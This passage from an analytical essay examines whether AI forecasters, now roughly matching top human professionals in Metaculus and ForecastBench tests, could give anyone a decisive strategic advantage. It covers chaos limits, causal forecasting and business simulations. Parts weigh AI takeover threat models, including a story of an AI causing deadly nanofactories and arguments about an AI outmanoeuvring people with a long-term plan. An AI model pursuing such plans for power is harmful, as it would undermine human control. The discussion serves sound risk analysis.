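| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% | No |

For the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus calculated a p-value of 0.00001, which practically rules out luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for summer 2026, meaning that two equally good teams would nearly always finish further apart than these did. The professionals have still won every season, and the best of them remain ahead of any single bot. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Adding more bots to the bot team doesn't help, because the weaker ones lower its score.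 A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer.

The difference is too small to settle with a hundred questions. Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring. On the table's scale, the bots' equivalent forecast could have been anywhere from about 76% to 82%. Either side could have had a modest lead, but a large lead for the bots would have shown up. The bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though each of these groups was small. All the questions had answers within a few months, so the results are little guide to how the two would compare on longer forecasts.

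In July 2026 Good Judgment cited FutureEval in its defence, because Metaculus had reported that its professionals led the bots by a large margin. That was true of the 2025 results, but the two 2026 results, which Metaculus published later, don't support the claim.

The Metaculus Cup is more public but a weaker test. Hundreds of people and bots compete each season on about fifty or sixty questions. The best bot came 25th in the Cup that ended in June 2025, and a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549 in the next one. Preseen's bot came third in spring 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, and one did, the first AI victory in the series, as the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported. Other bots also did well that season. Bots held five of the top ten places on 20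 August, before the season ended, according to de Neufville.

Luck matters a lot over so few questions. Astral Codex Ten noted that only two of the ten best humans from the spring were in the top ten again partway through the summer. If several bots are about as good as the best humans, one of them will sometimes win, so the victory is as consistent with bots matching the best humans as with bots surpassing them.

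Most of the entrants are also amateurs, and many answer only some of the questions, so a high placing is less impressive than it looks. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, cites one of Metaculus's own simple bots, which came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup. The bot was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

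### Copying the market

An AI forecaster could score well by copying a market's price. ForecastBench makes this easy, because each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, where 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with the prices.

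Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price to find out how much forecasters improve on it. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's baseline models had a median index of 51.5 when they didn't see the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 when they did. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made their forecasts less accurate than the price.

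The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some relied on them. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". But their index of 75.6 was well above the score for copying the prices, as was Cassi's 76.6. These two entries came closest to convincingly beating the market.

With 527 entries, a few will look good by chance. Dominus estimated that about 90 entries could plausibly have had no real edge or deficit. Chance alone would make about two of those 90 look significantly better than the market, and two did, Cassi and the superforecasters. Dominus argues that both deserve to be taken seriously because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is a good defence of the superforecasters, who have a long record elsewhere, but a weaker one of Cassi. The institute singled it out for its high place in the same rankings, so a lucky run on those questions would have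 helped it in both analyses.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tests the same charge differently. Vaticinus, which builds forecasting systems, measured how much combining a model's forecast with the market price improved predictions over the price alone. Over 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, adding the general-purpose models' forecasts raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% on average, and newer models did no better than older ones. Adding the superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%.

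The human figure is rough because it comes from a single round. The results also don't apply equally to every AI system, since Vaticinus mainly measured ordinary language models with fairly simple prompts. Systems that other teams had built to do their own research seemed to add somewhat more, though the evidence for this was fragile. The case that AI forecasters are copying is therefore much stronger for plain chatbots than for specialised forecasters. Bots also have less to copy in FutureEval because the professionals' forecasts stay hidden, although a bot might find a market price for some questions elsewhere.

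Good Judgment's other evidence comes from a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters, by Good Judgment's account, have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they gave a 100% chance of a cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was briefly below 90%. This single case is weak evidence, because forecasting 100% instead of 90% improves the Brier score by only 0.01, and it would take many such decisions to show a reliable difference.

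A system that repeats the market price gives its users a good probability but almost no advantage over rivals, who can look up the same price. Profits from trading against the market would be better evidence of independent skill, since copying the price earns nothing.

### What parity is worth

By November 2026, Alexander thought that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems. FutureEval, where the humans were live opponents who could confer, provides good support for the claim that AI forecasters equalled the best humans. The evidence that they beat them comes mostly from one Cup and part of ForecastBench. None of the tests shows the large, repeated wins over top humans that superhuman accuracy would produce. Whether such accuracy is possible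 depends on how predictable the world is.

AI's parity with top superforecasters may not extend to conditional forecasts, which planners need to compare options. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse at these. A system as good as the best humans can also share their blind spots. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. He considers this part of a pattern in which forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. Anyone competing for power through AI would especially need accurate forecasts of that progress.

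The first condition for a decisive strategic advantage is greater accuracy than one's rivals. Cheap AI forecasts that only match the best humans can meet this condition against some rivals, because few organisations use superforecasters at all. At $8 a question, a company could get forecasts on a thousand questions for $8,000, which might buy one forecast from a human team, and it could update the important ones every week. This could give it a real advantage in accuracy, over a wide range of decisions, against a competitor that relied on its managers' hunches. The advantage would disappear as soon as the competitor bought the same service. The competitor wouldn't need a secret model or a large laboratory to catch up, since hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring tournament.

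## Limits on how far ahead anyone can predict

AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best humans, but a decisive strategic advantage would probably require them to get well ahead. Whether they can depends on how much of the remaining forecasting error can be removed. Sceptics think little of it can be, because many of the events that matter for power are impossible to predict very far in advance, however intelligent the forecaster.

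### How small errors grow

The sceptical argument usually starts with chaos. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially over time. Even if such a system follows simple rules with no randomness, its future is hard to predict, because nobody can measure its present state exactly and any measurement error keeps growing.

Call the initial error δ and its growth rate λ. After a time t, the error is δe^(λt). A forecast stays useful until its error reaches a, the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives

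T = (1/λ) ln(a/δ).

As a made-up example, suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1°C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 3.2°C. That takes five doublings, so the forecast lasts 10 days. If the measurements become a thousand times more accurate, the forecast lasts about 20 days longer, because a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. (In the formula, λ is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day, and ln 1,000 ÷ 0.35 is about 20.) A second thousandfold improvement adds only about another 20 days.

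If a is the error of a simple base rate, such as the average temperature for the time of year, then T is the prediction horizon, the time beyond which the best forecast is no better than the base rate. More computing power can improve the calculation, but it can't supply missing measurements.

The weather is the best-studied case. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) write that large simulations of the atmosphere do worse than historical averages after about 10 days. At shorter range, the simulations have improved steadily, and Heninger and Johnson guess that this took exponentially more computing power because each extra day is so much harder to predict than the last. The formula somewhat overstates how far ahead forecasters can predict, since it assumes that errors of all sizes grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere, very small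 errors, such as a misplaced cloud, can double within hours, so measurements a thousand times better would extend forecasts by much less than 20 days.

AI has improved weather forecasts without removing this limit. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The AI model was up to 20% more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy.

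The limit on weather prediction may be further away than meteorologists thought. In 2025 the atmospheric scientists Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim took past forecasts by GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts fitted the weather that followed. The error at 10 days fell by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. Nobody could do this in real time, because it requires knowing the later weather. Part of the gain came from cancelling out GraphCast's faults, since the same starting conditions reduced another AI model's errors by 21% at most. AI models may also understate how fast the smallest errors grow, which would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

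### The pinball argument

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses a simpler system to argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. A ball bounces between three disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has radius R, and the gaps between them are at least L wide.

The ball could be on either of two parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, with radius R, the paths meet its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths leave in directions at least 2d/R apart. By the time they cross the gap L to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

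If the ball's starting position is uncertain by the width of an atom, or 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Someone who knew the starting position only to the nearest millimetre would face about the same uncertainty after two bounces. Ten million times more precision therefore extends the prediction by ten bounces. More precision can't extend it much further, because at the scale of atoms, quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

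Heninger concludes that skill has a ceiling wherever it depends on predicting chaotic motion. But he also describes how professional pinball players avoid this limit by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. They catch it with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* thought this refuted the argument. One accepted the mathematics but replied that something hard to predict isn't necessarily hard to control, and quoted the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Another listed ways to get a high score without playing well, such as steering the ball with magnets or reprogramming the machine.

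The critics are right that being unable to predict the ball's path far ahead doesn't limit a pinball player's score. But professionals succeed because pinball tables have ramps, which let them keep the ball where its motion is predictable. We can't tell from this example whether someone seeking power could also keep to the predictable parts of politics and war. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* expected that a capable AI could, since it would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

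Such an AI would still have to give up plans that depend on predicting chaotic events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which an AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that is too complicated for any human to follow and ends with deadly nanofactories. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on something chaotic. It acknowledges that few people rest their case for AI risk on a story like this. A plan to earn money, hire people and rent computers doesn't require such precise predictions.

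### How predictable people and societies are

Nobody has shown that politics is chaotic in the way the weather is. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) found evidence of both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at almost every scale, from single neurons to societies. Where the brain is chaotic, errors typically grow so fast that even a perfect copy of it would behave differently within about a second. People are still easy to predict in many ways. For example, most of them will turn up for work tomorrow. For whole societies, the evidence is thin and comes mostly from traffic and financial markets. Errors about politics have no known doubling time, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how far ahead an election or a coup becomes unpredictable.

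Heninger and Johnson point out that forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict its details, and that a superintelligence might do this better than people. For example, an analyst could use data from past decades to estimate the number of coups in the next decade without knowing where they will happen. But the statistics can also change unpredictably, for instance if a great power stops backing coups.

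Direct measurements of social prediction are more informative than the analogy with physics. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, covering each child from birth to age nine.

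The best predictions accounted for about 20% of the variation between families in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. The teams' complex machine-learning models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. This doesn't show that the outcomes were unpredictable in principle, because the data might have left out whatever mattered most, such as a helpful teacher or an illness in the family.

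Experts' political forecasts get less accurate as they look further ahead. In the research that preceded the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock found that they were near chance at about five years. But the decline depends on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues later examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A weapons programme takes many years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise, whereas a border can move after a sudden collapse. A superhuman forecaster might therefore be able to predict decades ahead on some questions and only weeks ahead on others.

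### Do longer horizons favour intelligence less?

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), use these limits to argue against the prospect of AI takeover. They accept that AI will process information far better than people do, but argue that this advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens. The error of even the best forecast eventually rises to match that of a simple rule of thumb, and a brilliant forecaster then does no better than anyone else who knows the rule. They quote Tetlock's advice that forecasters work on questions in the "Goldilocks zone", where effort helps most, and avoid those that are too easy or hopelessly hard.

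Barak and Edelman compare a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, because others can test a bridge design or a piece of software soon after it is finished. Nobody can test a ten-year corporate strategy that quickly, and its outcome depends on too many unpredictable people. They therefore expect the AI chief executive to have a small advantage over the human one, if any. By the same reasoning, an AI pursuing its own long-term plan would struggle to outmanoeuvre people who had AI tools for short-term work.

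A reader commented that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that none does. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but the AI would also have to recognise the winning strategy before trying it, and unpredictability makes that difficult.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the test scores of Swedish men from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which matched military draft records with later careers. At about 18, nearly all men took a written test of cognitive ability. Psychologists also interviewed those who scored average or higher and rated them for leadership. Both scores run from 1 to 9, and one point is half a standard deviation.

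| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |

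Doctors, lawyers and academics have higher cognitive scores than the people who run companies and countries. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population. Even the heads of large companies score, on average, only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

However, the data don't measure anyone's planning horizon. Leaders differ from doctors in many other ways, including how much they need people to like and follow them. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and some other useful quality, such as charisma, would produce the same figures. The leadership scores fit that explanation, since heads of large companies score highest in the table and academics lowest. Medicine and law, unlike politics, also select people through years of exams.

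Chief executives of larger companies tend to have higher intelligence scores. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence matters less at longer horizons, because if that were true, we might also expect it to matter less in bigger jobs. Members of parliament also score higher than mayors, but this is weaker evidence because Swedes often regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

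*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the draft records of 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom had run companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. Company size and pay both rose almost in a straight line with cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height, with no sign of levelling off. But the three traits together explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies receive, and even less of the differences in company performance under different chief executives. For every head of a large company, more than a hundred managers had a better combination of traits than the median large-company head but never got such a job in the seven years of the study.

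Among people, a high test score seems to help a little in reaching the top and to matter less afterwards. This gives modest support to Barak and Edelman's conclusion but not to their explanation, because the study doesn't compare short horizons with long ones. The study also covers only humans. An AI that could read every document in a company and run thousands of copies of itself would differ from a human chief executive much more than two people whose draft test scores are two points apart differ from each other.

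The theoretical argument is stronger than the Swedish evidence, but AI Impacts thinks it needs correcting. Predictability depends on how chaotic a system is, as well as how far ahead one looks. Finding the best rule of thumb can also take great skill, so a clever planner may keep some advantage even where detailed prediction fails. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between superintelligent AI and humans with simpler AI tools may be smaller than many people expect, but that Barak and Edelman haven't shown it to be close to zero.

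### How close people are to the limit

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable prediction, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They particularly meant teams of people with simple automated tools. They think AI can far surpass people at chess because human limitations matter so much there, but that few real-world tasks are like this. In forecasting, they argue, no skill or computation could remove most of the remaining error, and trained people are already close to the limit.

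The prediction still held in December 2026, since the bots in Metaculus's contests had roughly matched the team of professionals but not surpassed it. Those contests cover much more than geopolitics, so they are only a rough test of the prediction.

A tie is also hard to interpret, because an AI that has reached a ceiling and one that is about to pass human level look the same at that point. Astral Codex Ten estimated in July 2026 that the best bots were about five points behind the top professionals on Metaculus's scale and that bots were gaining 0.9 points a month. If the trend continues, the best bots will lead by a similar margin in July 2027. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the improvement will stop before then. Astral Codex Ten, which usually disagrees with them, had found no decisive refutation of their view and expected a clear answer within two years.

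Existing scores only put an upper bound on the error that no forecaster could avoid. The expected Brier score of a forecast is the forecaster's own error plus an irreducible part, and the outcomes alone can't separate the two. Luck aside, the irreducible part can't be larger than the best score anyone achieves. On ForecastBench's market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083, so the irreducible error was probably between 0 and 0.083. If it was near 0.083, there is little left to gain on such questions.

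If it was half that, the gain could be large. A well-calibrated forecaster who is always 91% sure has a Brier score of about 0.083 and is wrong about once in 11 questions. One who is always 96% sure has slightly less than half that score and is wrong once in 25.

The best humans and the best AI systems have similar forecasting scores, which is some evidence that both are close to a limit. The scores could also be similar because humans and AI systems miss the same things, since they rely on much the same public information and language models learned much of what they know from human writing.

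Irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. One commenter in the pinball discussion said that a coin toss is pure chance to a person watching but could be predictable to a robot with a high-speed camera. Similarly, the public might do no better than guess whether a minister will resign, while someone who has read the minister's messages might be almost certain. An AI might therefore gain more from access to private information than from better reasoning about public information. A government or a large technology company would get that access more easily than a start-up.

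*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if chaos made planning useless, it would also make human planning useless, yet people plan successfully all the time. Sceptics therefore have to claim that humans have already found nearly all the regularities in the world. The essay argues that there is no good reason to assume this, especially since most people expect human knowledge to keep growing.

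The objection succeeds against the view that chaos rules out superhuman planning altogether, but not against Heninger and Johnson's view that AI probably has plenty of room to surpass humans at many tasks and little at some others. It also doesn't show that the undiscovered regularities are in politics, where people have searched hard for a long time, rather than in biology or engineering.

### Events without precedent

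Forecasters do worst where the past is a poor guide, and progress in AI has been the clearest recent example. Top forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, and that year it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A single miss could be bad luck, but the yearly underestimates that Alexander reports are hard to explain that way.

Forecasts of gradual progress have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts in a survey with the results at the end of the year. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on the hacking test Cybench, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Forecasters can extrapolate from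 past test scores, but they had no past results to use for famous unsolved problems, because AI had never solved one.

Forecasting methods may add to the problem. Favouring the status quo, as Metaculus prompts its bots to do, works well on most questions but badly on the few where something new happens. Tests made up mostly of ordinary questions hardly penalise this, so a system could score very well on them and still miss the events that matter most in a struggle for power.

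At least some of this error was reducible. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found that AI experts had also been too cautious but had done better than superforecasters. People inside a laboratory who had seen an unreleased model's mathematical work could presumably have done better still. A company's greatest forecasting advantage might therefore be in predicting its own technology, even if it was no better than others at predicting elections.

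It can be hard to know when to distrust a forecaster that is usually right. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres, and got estimates of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who wanted such a treaty, was not persuaded because the question was unlike those the systems had forecast well. He may be right, but people tend to say the same about forecasts they dislike. Any leader who relied on an AI forecaster to plan something unprecedented, such as a seizure of power, would face the same problem.

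### Using a short horizon many times

A forecaster with a short horizon can still gain a great deal by using a small advantage repeatedly. Suppose a company makes bets in which it gains or loses the same amount, and it is right 52% of the time. Its chance of being ahead is 52% after one bet, about 62% after 100 and 89% after 1,000, and after 10,000 it is almost certain to be ahead. None of these bets has to involve a forecast more than a few days ahead. AI suits this approach because it can research hundreds of questions a week.

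The calculation depends on the bets being small and independent. Ordinary business offers many decisions of this kind, such as what to stock, whom to hire and when to buy. A bid for control of a country or the world probably includes a few decisions that are large and hard to reverse, and being right 52% of the time is little help with a coup that can be tried only once. Bets can also fail together, as a thousand investments that all assume peace could if war broke out.

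Predicting better than rivals matters more than predicting almost perfectly. As another commenter on the pinball argument put it, an AI doesn't need to beat physics, only humans. Chaos limits how far ahead everyone can predict, so an actor that can predict two weeks ahead has an advantage over rivals who can predict one week ahead, even if nobody can predict three. But the limit also caps that advantage. Once the rivals can also predict two weeks ahead, the leader can't regain its lead by thinking harder about the same information.

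A strategist could also divide a ten-year plan into many short steps and revise it after each one, so no single forecast would have to cover ten years. It would then need to know the effects of each possible step, which is a different skill from predicting what will happen regardless of its actions.

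## From predicting events to choosing actions

Most questions on ForecastBench and Metaculus are about events that the forecaster can't influence. Even an excellent forecast of such events can mislead a strategist choosing between actions.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Take a business group that wants to avoid a recession next year and is deciding whether to spend money on helping the government win the coming election. Call a recession Y and a government defeat X. The group could ask for any of three probabilities:

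- P(Y), the chance of a recession;
- P(Y | X), the chance of a recession given that the government loses, which is a conditional forecast;
- P(Y | do(X)), the chance of a recession if somebody made the government lose and changed nothing else beforehand, which is a causal forecast.

The conditional and causal forecasts can differ when something else affects both the election and the economy. In the made-up numbers below, the economy may be weak before the vote, and the election result has no effect on it.

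| Economy before the vote | Chance of this | Chance the government loses | Chance of a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Strong | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The overall chance of a recession is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. Governments that lose have usually had a weak economy, so the chance of a recession is about 36% given a defeat and 16% given a victory. Both conditional forecasts are correct, and an investor who hears the election result should use the one that applies. But the business group would be wasting its money, because the causal forecast is 26% whoever wins.

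The example is a simplified version of one of Alexander's. In his, tariffs and a war damage the economy, the Democrats win an American election as a result, and the economy stays bad afterwards.

To get from conditional forecasts to a causal one, the group can make a separate forecast for each state of the economy, then average them by how likely each state was before the vote. If Z is the state of the economy,

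P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

Experts Alexander consulted suggested that AI could do this with many background factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team, but an AI system could handle them all for about $8,000. The method fails if the list of factors leaves out an important common cause. It also fails if the list includes consequences of the election, such as a fall in share prices the next day, because holding those fixed hides part of the election's effect. At least one company already tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

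Companies that sell AI forecasts recognise the distinction. The instructions in FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommend one tool for conditions outside the customer's control and another, called "decision", for choices such as which supplier to use.

### Searching through possible actions

A planner that can forecast the effect of an action still has to find a good action. A plan with ten steps and five options at each step has almost ten million versions. Even an AI forecaster that uses little compute couldn't examine them all carefully, so the planner has to reject most of them based on rough estimates.

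A wide search also tends to pick plans that look better than they are. Suppose a system compares 1,000 plans, each with a 20% chance of working, and its estimates are typically off by about 10 percentage points. The plan that looks best will seem to have about a 50% chance, because its estimate has the largest upward error. Comparing more plans makes this worse. A careful planner would re-evaluate the top plans using fresh evidence, but speed alone can't make up for poor causal forecasts.

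### Tests in simulated worlds

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't entirely understand the concept. The experts expected this to improve gradually, and in November 2026 they wouldn't guess whether AI was better or worse than the average smart person at conditional questions. Prediction markets rarely offer such questions, partly because they have to refund everyone if the condition isn't met. AI systems therefore also have fewer market prices to copy.

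Causal forecasts are even harder to check, because each election happens only once. Researchers can, however, replay a computer game from a saved point with one thing changed. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim*, using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. They copied saved games and either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. The computer then played on from the altered save to show the effect. Lee and colleagues report a small average gain for all nine models on both changes, but present these tests as a demonstration.

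In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a much larger version of *ForecastBench-Sim*. They paused eight Freeciv games at turn 60 and had the computer continue each one 1,000 times. They asked 24 language models for the probability of a later event, such as two civilisations being at war on turn 150. Then they revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as a civilisation losing three cities, and asked again. The correct answer to the second question was how often the event happened in the continuations where the fact was true.

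The replays give each event's true probability, so the table shows errors relative to that probability rather than to a single outcome. The last column converts the average squared error into a typical error in percentage points.

| Forecast after the fact was revealed | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the language models | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Base rate from the other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
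| True probability before the fact, still ignoring it | 0.015 | 12 points |

When the fact mattered noticeably, models moved their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. No model beat the base rate. The last row of the table suggests that most of the error came from misjudging how the games were likely to go before the models learned the fact. A forecaster that knew the original probability and ignored the news would have done far better than any of the models.

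These results probably understate what AI can do. Lee and colleagues mostly used the lowest reasoning settings and gave the models a written report without a map, while the base rate drew on thousands of replays of other games. They also did not compare the models with humans.

The November study tested causal questions with a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. The models had to predict how many people would catch the disease if a quarter, half or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. This is encouraging, but the question included the vaccine's exact effectiveness, whereas a strategist rarely knows how well a speech, a bribe or a sanction will work. Neither version of *ForecastBench-Sim* includes the same question in both conditional and causal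 form, so we don't know whether the models would have made the mistake in the election example.

### Judging leaders, institutions and ventures

Most political plans depend on how other people react, so a planner has to judge what leaders want and whether they mean what they say. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) studied where AI agents get this wrong. Its test, Bench to the Future 2, has 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025. Each question comes with about 10,000 stored web pages, so agents can research it later without learning the outcome.

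Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate single agent, with a Brier score of 0.131, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.143, GPT-5.4 with 0.151 and Grok 4.20 with 0.165. Liptay and colleagues at FutureSearch also built a more elaborate system that scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus on the same questions. That difference of 0.011 is about how much a perfect forecaster's score would worsen if every probability were off by 10 percentage points.

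Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of Opus's forecasts, chosen because they were its least accurate or fell furthest behind the better system. The experts thought most of them were reasonable but found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Some of these errors were in method, such as showing that an extreme outcome was unlikely and then underrating a milder one. Others came from misjudging leaders' incentives or whether leaders would carry out their stated plans.

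One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new national strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. Their union was already holding a two-week warning strike, and its president had said the next one would be "total" with "no going back". Opus gave a new strike a 72% chance. But the president had also said the union would meet before deciding, and talks had made progress on five of its seven demands. The better system gave 30%. Part of its reasoning was that the union usually allows the government several weeks after a warning strike and that universities close for Christmas. The union suspended the warning strike and later signed an agreement. Opus had treated a bargaining position as a commitment, and its final reasoning left out the planned meeting, which it had read about.

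Opus made the opposite mistake about a Brazilian recycling bill that had repeatedly failed to reach a vote. It gave the bill a 30% chance of passing the lower house that year, mainly because of those delays and opposition from industry. It ran 17 searches about the bill but none about the UN climate summit that Brazil was due to host in November. The better system gave 70%, reasoning that the government would want an achievement to present at the summit. The bill passed 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, Opus found out about the summit but still gave only 35%.

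Since the experts reviewed mainly bad forecasts, we can't use their findings to estimate how often such errors occur, and newer models may make fewer of them. The findings suggest that better reasoning about public information could still improve forecasts. The better system's answers focused much more on how its forecast might be wrong, but Liptay and colleagues had set the structure of those answers, which may explain part of the difference.

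AI has done better at judging which new products people will pay for. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested 19 language models on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The models read anonymous summaries of the projects and predicted which project in each pair would raise more. Each model compared every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers together made the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

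| Forecaster | Correlation with the final ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Gemini's advantage over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its advantage over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), particularly since Gemini was the best of 19 models. Combining several models, or models with people, didn't beat Gemini alone.

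Csaszar and colleagues call this strategic foresight, and choosing between investments is part of strategy, but the models were still predicting events. The researchers didn't test whether the models could tell a founder if a lower price or a different design would raise more money. Their results also don't refute the sceptics they cite, who argue that the best strategies come from new theories about cause and effect rather than from patterns in past data. An investor can profit by picking the best of 30 existing projects, but an entrepreneur has to think of a new one.

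### Running a business

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests planning more directly by giving an AI agent $1 million and a simulated software company to build up over 500 days. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers, while competitors improve and customers' tastes change. Only three of the 16 models finished their best run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million and GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million, but GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs.

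A simple program that followed fixed rules made $15.8 million. The comparison slightly favors the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the rules in the simulator and reported the best one. They also estimated, very roughly, that a company could make up to $2.2 billion, so both the agents and the program missed most of what was available.

Each week the agents also had to predict how much cash they would have in four weeks. Early in the simulation, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the three profitable models, made much smaller errors than three models that went bankrupt every time. These two models also wrote more "if-then" plans. Better forecasts may have helped them, but a more capable model would probably be better at both forecasting and management anyway.

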